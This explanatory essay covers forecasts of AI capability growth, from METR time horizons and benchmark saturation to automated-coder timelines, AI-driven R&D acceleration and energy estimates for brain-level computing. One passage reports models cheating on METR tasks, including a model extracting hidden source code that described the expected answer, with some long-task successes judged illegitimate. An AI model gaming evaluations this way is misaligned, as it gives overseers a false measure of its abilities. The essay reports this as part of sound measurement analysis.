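METR starts by timing skilled people on software and research tasks that take anything from a second to 16 hours. For the original version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) combined two collections of tasks with 66 new short ones. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it run code and work by itself, then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

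odds of success = (H ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Fitting the curve gives H, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

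For the best public models of early 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The odds of success were therefore even on 12-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on tasks one-eighth as long, which makes β about 2/3. The same curve would put the 90% horizon at 27 minutes and the 99% horizon at 44 seconds.

Those last two figures are unreliable because a few badly written tasks could distort the results at such high success rates. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there is no data at 95% or 99%, and that 50% is a low standard when unreliability is the main problem with these systems. He is right that 50% is low, but a stricter threshold mostly just delays the dates. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the eightfold gap between them amounts to a delay of three doublings.

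Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the 50% horizons of leading models up to February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new measurements, adds Mythos:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
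| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last figure is a lower bound because METR couldn't reliably measure beyond 16 hours with the tasks it had at the time. The figure for Opus 4.6 is already very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, nearly a year of progress at the recent rate.

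When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows less than fourfold a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one. The faster rate is based on fewer models, but a forecast that uses the slower rate assumes that progress will slow down again.

Other measurements support a real change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Part of that gain may be a one-off, because companies could quickly multiply their spending on reasoning training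 while it was small, but they can't do so indefinitely.

### From 16 hours to a work-year

Megan Kinniment, a researcher at METR, counts a month of work as 167 hours, according to 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, a Taiwanese news report. A work-year is about 2,000 hours. The calculation is:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

Starting from 16 hours, a work-month is 3.4 doublings away and a work-year 7.0.

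| Starting point and doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours in spring 2026, 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 16 hours in spring 2026, 196 days | Early 2028 | About the end of 2029 |
| 40 hours in September 2026, 3.6 months | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The last row uses METR's newest results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from the news site The Information.

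Astra's result is close to the faster trend. Growth from 16 hours would reach 40 hours in about August 2026 at the faster rate and around the end of that year at the slower one. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed and 16 hours was only a minimum.

All these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant, which also requires enough money, chips and electricity. Even a small, steady change in the doubling time would move the dates considerably. If the next seven doublings take four months each, they take 28 months in total. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, the total is 38 months, and if each later one takes 10% less, it is 21 months.

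In that last case, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) accepts that AGI could arguably do tasks of any length, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. But METR also says there is little data on how much faster, and that the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on the answer.

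### What a long horizon leaves out

A work-year horizon wouldn't mean that an AI could do a person's job for a year. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that last months involve other people. The tasks also don't include conversations with a manager, so METR says it's unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could work alone for three years or would need normal supervision. Separate tasks also don't show whether an AI can keep learning on the job, as an employee must, because a model that forgets everything after each task is at no disadvantage on the next.

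In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. He also points out that the tasks differ from real work in ways METR acknowledges. A computer scores every task, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

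If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. Naam says that an expert in a particular field may finish tasks in that field up to ten times faster than the skilled programmers METR uses as its standard. A tenfold correction would delay the dates by 3.3 doublings, or 10 months at the faster growth rate and 21 at the slower one.

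Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts.

In an earlier review, which Metavert summarises, METR judged at least 16% of the successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Discounting them would reduce a 50% success rate to 42%. On the curve for early 2026, that would shorten a 12-hour horizon to about 7.4 hours, a loss of less than one doubling. The effect on dates is small unless cheating becomes more common as models improve.

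Data on real work inside AI companies pose the most direct challenge. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 on how often their models complete tasks of different lengths. He finds 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from METR's results are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

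Closing a gap of that size would take only about five doublings, or 15 months at the fast rate. But Naam's main objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend. If that continues, the gap will keep widening. His data may understate the improvement, because staff choose which tasks to give the models and may hand over harder tasks of the same length as the models get better. Still, five months of slow growth on real tasks is a good reason to doubt that a work-year horizon on METR's tasks would mean a work-year of useful research.

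For its November update, METR also tested models' judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them, so progress in coding and mathematics may be weak evidence of progress in work whose quality takes months to judge.

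Almost all of this evidence concerns software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied similar methods to self-driving and to operating ordinary computer programs, but often with less reliable data. Neither the original tasks nor the new ones test whether a machine can repair a roof or nurse a patient. HLMI and full automation of labour both require physical work, so even a perfect forecast of METR's horizon could not show when either will arrive.

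### Benchmarks that reach 100%

Other benchmarks test some abilities that METR's tasks miss. ARC-AGI-3, for example, measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, which ought to depend less on remembered knowledge. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best score it found was about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

That score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness, which treats all models alike. The 99.9% came from a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. With that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The neutral score is better for comparing models, but the higher one is a fair measure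 of what Astra can do with suitable tools. The Foundation doesn't regard either score as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, are also close to the maximum. The best score was about 5% at the test's launch in July 2025, according to the Chinese news site QbitAI. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. This is strong evidence of progress in mathematics, but it provides only a short trend to extrapolate from, and the test can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one.

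The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly avoids this by combining many benchmarks into a single score, so that new tests can replace old ones. Researchers can also use it to check whether one surprising result is part of a wider jump. Marcus notes that Mythos, whose time horizon had alarmed many people, was close to the existing trend on the ECI. However, the index has no natural human level, so anyone who wants a date from it must decide which score corresponds to a person. Its benchmarks are also mostly ones with answers that a computer can check.

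### Forecasting an automated coder

The AI Futures Project tries to connect such trends to the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model projects effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. The group estimates in three ways how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

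One forecast uses METR's time horizons, the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. He lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier. The group says it is unclear whether any finite horizon is the right threshold.

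Its preferred method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced in August, starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the amount above 1:

years to automated coder = doubling time in years × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The current speed-up is hard to measure, but the date is less sensitive to it than one might expect:

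| Speed-up in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in an April survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

The doubling time affects the date more. Kokotajlo derived it partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported a 1.25-fold speed-up and, seven months later, a fourfold one. If the true doubling time were ten months, his other figures would give a date of early 2030.

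The remaining method uses AI companies' revenue, which is easier to measure than productivity because customers are spending money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of the acceleration came from fast-growing Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly companies adopt AI, so it's an indirect measure of how well a model codes.

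Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all extrapolate the same few years of rapid growth and rely on the same projection of computing. The group's own members also disagree widely:

| Forecaster | Median in January 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 10% to 90% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
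| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The forecasts had moved the other way a few months earlier. At the end of December 2025, a new version of the model put automated coding in the 2030s, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. The group made the April revision mainly because of METR's faster trend and new models that stayed on it. Frequent revisions are reasonable when evidence arrives this fast, but someone who adopted the group's median in January would have had to change it by more than a year within three months.

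### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An automated coder matters mainly because it could speed up the development of better AI. If it did, each doubling would come sooner than the one before, and extrapolations that assume a constant rate would give dates that are too late. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that their models already help substantially with this work, but both companies benefit if people believe this.

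METR gathered more independent evidence by working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen people, and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

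On the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

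Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and finishing each person's tasks 12 times faster doesn't mean the company develops models 12 times faster, because training runs and experiments still take time and computing power. The amount of code is misleading for similar reasons. Anthropic said in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa of METR argued that this implies a speed-up of just over 2 times for each researcher.

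The finding of a twofold acceleration is uncertain. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Naam argues that the acceleration may partly reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The acceleration is also much clearer when the data includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress.

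The share of the speed-up that comes from AI is even less certain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as an explanation, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

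Results have been less impressive when AI works on research alone. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a public challenge that volunteers had been working on since 2024. People spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. With budgets of up to $10,000, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the two weakest made no real progress. The challenge was hard because volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and newer models may do better. But the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and rarely contributes independently.

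Despite these doubts, METR's assessment moved the AI Futures Project's dates more than anything else that year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as before. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for a fairly similar definition.

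The group's simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model gives February 2027, but only when the group keeps just the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November at less than 4%, so the new date comes from a small group of unusual simulations. A result that unlikely could mean that AI is on an unusually fast path, or that the model or METR's estimate is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but didn't reach a firm conclusion.

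Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees that the forecasts should have moved earlier, but thinks some people are overreacting to one report. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless companies or governments slow development down.

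## Energy estimates from physics and brain simulation

Even if an AI could match people by the earliest of these dates, it might use too much power to be practical. Estimates of that power differ even more than the dates do. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and at that minimum a brain's worth of computing could run on a few milliwatts. Scaling up a detailed simulation of brain tissue gives an estimate higher than humanity's total power use. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much computing a mind needs.

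### The least energy that computing can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case, so the memory has fewer possible states and therefore less entropy. The total entropy of the memory and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. Physicists call the smallest possible amount the Landauer limit:

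energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 K, so the limit in a brain is 1.38×10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3×10⁻²¹ joules.

Carlsmith uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to set an upper bound on the brain's computing. Dividing 20 watts by 3×10⁻²¹ joules per erasure gives at most 7×10²¹ erasures a second. This bound is generous, because perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep rather than signaling. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), Sandberg got 1.6×10²² from the same 20 watts, but only because he put the minimum energy per erasure at less than half its correct value.

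A limit on bit erasures also limits FLOP/s, because an ordinary arithmetic operation combines two numbers into one and so erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, 7×10²¹ erasures a second allow at most about 9×10²⁰ operations a second, close to the 10²¹ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks a machine is unlikely to need. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. The most efficient digital multiplier he cites erases 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the cap to about 10¹⁹ operations a second.

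The same numbers imply that, at 512 erasures per operation, a machine would need at least 1.5 milliwatts to run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1.5 kilowatts to run at 10²¹ FLOP/s. Thermodynamics therefore doesn't rule out an efficient brain-level computer. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) reaches the same conclusion, but adds that going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a lot of energy.

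### When the cap applies

The cap on erasures implies a cap on FLOP/s only if the brain's operations resemble those of a computer. Carlsmith illustrates this with another bridge analogy. If each brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of an old brick bridge used 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. But if the old bridge is steel, the amount of mortar is a poor guide to how many bricks would replace it.

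Some operations erase no information. Swapping two bits requires no minimum energy, as *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) points out, because swapping them again restores the original. A computer can make multiplication reversible by keeping one of the inputs. In principle, any computation can be made reversible, so a brain that used reversible steps could do more computing than an estimate based on its erasures would imply.

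Physicists disagree about how much energy reversible computing could save. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute thinks it saves nothing in a machine that will be used again, because erasing the stored intermediate results and the old input would take as much energy as had been saved (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Other experts told Carlsmith that a computer can clear most of the stored results by running its steps backwards instead of erasing them.

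The answer also depends on which energy use is counted. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a machine with a free supply of blank memory can record information while releasing almost no heat. Blanking that memory took energy, but that energy was spent outside the part of the system being measured. The limit applies again once the machine has to reuse its own memory. A brain is closer to that case because it reuses the same cells for decades.

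Wolpert also cautions that Landauer's original formula describes a memory with two equally likely states and surroundings at one temperature, whereas a brain constantly receives new inputs and is never in equilibrium. He thinks a rigorous calculation would be a large research project. He accepts 7×10²¹ as a first rough cap on erasures but expects the brain to perform far fewer, because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon.

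Cell chemistry gives a lower cap on the brain's computing rate. Cells get energy from a molecule called ATP, and using one molecule releases about 36 times the Landauer limit. The brain uses at most about 2×10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. Christiano is very confident that a brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do anything as useful as one FLOP, which implies less than 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind stronger than the purely thermodynamic one, although they depend on expert judgement about what counts as useful.

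### From operations to watts

Real chips are nowhere near the Landauer limit, so their power depends on how many operations they get from each joule:

power in watts = FLOP/s ÷ FLOP per joule

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses 10¹² FLOP per joule for AI hardware in 2026. Nvidia's B200 chip can in theory reach about four times that with 16-bit numbers, but Sharma chose a lower figure to allow for moving data, cooling and idle time. That allowance is a judgement, so the table also shows the preprint's figures for El Capitan, a supercomputer that does precise scientific arithmetic, and for the advertised peak of Nvidia's R200 with very imprecise 4-bit numbers.

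| Computing for one brain | El Capitan (6×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule) | Sharma's figure (10¹²) | R200 peak (2.5×10¹³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 170 W | 10 W | 0.4 W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 17 kW | 1 kW | 40 W |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1.7 MW | 100 kW | 4 kW |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 17 GW | 1 GW | 40 MW |

Power varies by a factor of about 400 across the table's columns and by a factor of 100 million down its rows, or 10,000 without the last row. The amount of computing a brain needs therefore matters far more than the choice of chip. Studying neuroscience or working AI systems would improve the power estimate more than studying chip specifications.

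The formula also doesn't show how much energy goes to fetching data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation, and about 5 picojoules to read one bit from a chip's main memory. Reading a 16-bit parameter therefore takes about 80 picojoules. If a network uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition before fetching the next, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 40 kilowatts instead of 1.

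Data centres save most of the energy needed to fetch parameters by fetching each one once and using it for many people's requests. A thousand copies of one network in a data centre can therefore use much less power per copy than a single network in a robot.

Sharma applies his figure to the world's energy use. At his assumed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, each brain-equivalent takes 10 kilowatts. Humanity uses about 2×10¹³ watts of energy in all forms, enough to run 2 billion brain-equivalents if it all went to computing. The world's data centres drew an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024. After allowing for overheads and assuming that AI used 5 to 30% of the remaining power, he estimates AI's total computation at 1.8×10²¹ to 1.1×10²² FLOP/s, or roughly 200,000 to 1 million brain-equivalents.

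Sharma's conclusions are more optimistic than his numbers support. He writes that the world already has tens of millions of brain-equivalents, but running them would take about 1% of all human energy use, several times what data centres draw. He also concludes that physical capacity isn't the constraint on machine thought. At his 2026 figures, one brain-equivalent for each of 8 billion people would take 8×10¹³ watts, four times all the energy that people use. This second conclusion holds only if chips become much more efficient or a brain needs less computing than he assumes. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the total would fall to 40% of human energy use.

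### Scaling up a brain simulation

The highest estimates come from detailed models of biological tissue. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argues that energy requirements make superintelligence very unlikely with present chip technology. Its evidence comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates parts of a mouse's brain. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours.

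They scale this up in three steps:

- A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
- The simulation runs about 30,000 times slower than real tissue, so keeping up with a brain would take 30,000 times as much power.
- A superintelligence should surpass a person about as much as a person surpasses a chimpanzee. Because a chimpanzee's brain is a third the size of a human's, they multiply by three.

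They combine these steps in what they call the Erasi equation:

power = brain's power × relative inefficiency of computers × number of brains × margin of superiority

Their values give 12 W × 2.7×10¹³ × 1 × 3 = 9.7×10¹⁴ watts, almost 50 times all human energy use. They also calculate that a machine able to outthink all 8 billion people at once would need 7.8×10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. The single-brain estimate is more relevant, because a machine could be far more capable than any one person without equalling everyone combined.

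The equation contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.3×10⁸, not the paper's 9×10⁸. Correcting this lowers the final answer to 2.4×10¹⁴ watts. That is still 12 times all human energy use, so the error doesn't affect the paper's argument much.

Multiplying by 30,000 is reasonable because a machine that has to do eight hours of work within a second needs proportionally more power.

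The estimate is so high mainly because it assumes so much computing. The simulation ran on hardware rated at 1.46×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Eight hours at that rate comes to about 4×10¹⁹ operations for one second of activity in 10 million neurons, so a whole human brain would need about 4×10²³ FLOP/s. That is roughly 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate and close to the 10²⁴ FLOP/s he gives for simulating every neuron's branches in detail.

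The hardware was also inefficient by 2026 standards, performing about 5×10⁹ FLOP per joule, less than a hundredth of Sharma's figure. Replacing both inputs reduces the power for one real-time brain from about 8×10¹³ watts to 1 kilowatt, so these two differences account for the entire gap between the estimates.

Better hardware alone wouldn't make such a simulation practical. The simulation needs more precise arithmetic than AI does, so the El Capitan supercomputer is a fairer comparison than an AI chip. At El Capitan's efficiency, simulating one brain would still take about 7 terawatts (7×10¹² watts), a third of all human energy use. Stiefel and Coggan are right that nobody can simulate a brain this way, but their argument applies to AI only if AI needs a comparable amount of computing.

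### Does equal intelligence need equal computing?

Stiefel and Coggan argue that a machine matching the human brain must do as much computing as the brain does, and that networks of highly simplified neurons won't be enough. They accept that the machine needn't copy the brain's structure, and that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. They compare the computing to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it.

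The comparison assumes what needs to be proved. The work needed to pull a cart depends on friction and distance, regardless of what pulls it. Nobody has a similar formula for how much computing a thought requires, and the amount can vary enormously with the method. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a computer takes microseconds. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour, while a 100-watt processor that finishes in 100 microseconds uses 0.01 joules.

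Stiefel and Coggan argue that success at narrow tasks doesn't count, because intelligence means handling new situations, not following a clever program. Sorting is not intelligence, and the brain's slow, redundant methods may be part of what makes it flexible. But AI agents built on networks of the simplified neurons that the paper dismissed can now complete software tasks that take people a week. The paper's argument is stronger for physical work. It claimed in 2023 that building a footpath takes more computing than any AI could then do, and recent progress in software is little evidence that AI can do such work now.

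Sandberg, by contrast, concludes that the brain's energy use is almost no guide to how much an AI would need. He points out that simpler neuron models can cut energy use by a factor of about 100, and specialised hardware by another factor of 10 to 100. An AI that works directly with high-level ideas might need no equivalent of the brain's billions of firing neurons. In his view, the brain shows only that some system can achieve human-level intelligence on 20 watts.

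This refutes the claim that AI must use an enormous amount of power, but it doesn't show that AI will use little, because the first working method engineers find could be much less efficient than the brain. Sandberg accepts that nobody can calculate the true requirement without understanding intelligence, and adds that once we understand it, the question would hardly matter.

Sandberg was responding to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed in 2015 that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Krauss thought that computers' energy efficiency doubled every three years, so matching a 10-watt brain would take 40 doublings, or 120 years. Sandberg answered that the doubling time had been 1.57 years, which shortens the wait to 63 years. He also calculated that if each operation used 25 billionths of a joule, then the average for the world's computers,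 Krauss's figure implied 4×10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain.

That average included many old machines. A good graphics card of the time used about 0.04 billionths of a joule per operation, which lowers Krauss's figure from 10 terawatts to 16 gigawatts. At Sharma's efficiency, the same number of operations would take 400 megawatts.

In a better-known estimate from the late 2000s, Kwabena Boahen, a Stanford engineer who designs brain-like chips, said that a robot with a processor as smart as a human brain would need at least 10 megawatts. The supercomputer Roadrunner performed about 4×10⁸ FLOP per joule in 2008, so 10 megawatts would have supported about 4×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At Sharma's efficiency, that much computing takes about 4 kilowatts. Boahen's figure may have been reasonable for the hardware of its day, but people who repeat it without a date overstate the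 power needed now.

### The energy to evolve an AI

All these estimates concern running a finished machine. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, asks how much energy it would take to produce one by artificial evolution, in which a computer generates virtual creatures, tests them and breeds from the best. He is a roboticist in Bristol, and he expects the cost to rule this method out. His formula is:

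total energy = generations × population × energy to simulate and test one creature

He starts from a simulated robot with a neural network about the size of the 302-neuron nervous system of *C. elegans*. It uses about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times as much as a tiny living animal. He estimates that a network as complex as a human brain would use 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy as the robot, or 25 megawatts to 2.5 gigawatts. He guesses that simulating and testing one such creature would take 10¹⁷ joules. He multiplies this by a million to account for all the generations, individuals, species and failed attempts, which gives 10²³ joules, almost 200 times what humanity used in 2010.

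Winfield calls his figure of a million a very optimistic guess. Cotra's evolution anchor requires 10⁴¹ FLOP, which at 10¹² FLOP per joule would take 10²⁹ joules. That is a million times Winfield's total, which shows how uncertain such figures are. Copying evolution is infeasible for now under either estimate, but AI companies train networks instead, which takes far less energy. Sharma estimates that one of the largest training runs of 2026 uses 3×10¹⁴ joules, about 300 million times less than Winfield's total.

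Winfield also proposes a general rule that simulating a complex system takes more energy than the system uses. This is plausible for a faithful simulation, and the worm and Blue Brain fit it. His other example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He says it used 50,000 times as much energy as Lee, who burned about 170 kilocalories in two hours.

That comparison doesn't support the rule, because AlphaGo was playing Go, not simulating Sedol. The ratio of 50,000 also looks too high. Sedol's 170 kilocalories average about 100 watts, so at that ratio AlphaGo would have drawn 5 megawatts. The ratio would fit a 1-megawatt machine and a 20-watt brain, so Winfield may have applied a figure for the brain alone to the whole body.

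### How close the brain is to the limit

If the brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, no machine could do the same computation on much less power. Published estimates of how close the brain is to this physical limit differ by a factor of billions.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) places the brain close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information. It estimates that the brain can do at most 6.24×10¹⁸ operations a second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits. The minimum power for that is 2.37 watts, and the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, 1.26 times as much. But this ratio depends on the estimated number of operations per second. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the minimum would be 0.4 milliwatts, and the brain would be using about 8,000 times that.

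Measurements of single events suggest a far less efficient brain:

- Storing one bit at a synapse takes about 7 million times the Landauer limit, according to figures in *Information thermodynamics* (2024).
- One spike uses as much energy as 7.8 billion erasures, by the calculation in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020).
- In a simple model that Sandberg describes, a network loses about one bit of information per spike. For 10¹¹ neurons that fire once a second, the minimum power is 3×10⁻¹⁰ watts, about 70 billion times less than the brain uses.

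These comparisons may understate the brain's efficiency. A spike delivers its signal to thousands of synapses, and its timing can carry information too, so counting it as one bit understates what it does. Sandberg also argues that synapses are quite efficient. Running the Hodgkin-Huxley model at every synapse would take 1.2 million operations per second per synapse. At the correct Landauer limit, a 20-watt computer at body temperature could erase only about seven bits per operation, so it couldn't run the model even with 8-bit numbers. But this argument works only if all that arithmetic is necessary, and Izhikevich's model, which needs far fewer operations, suggests that it isn't.

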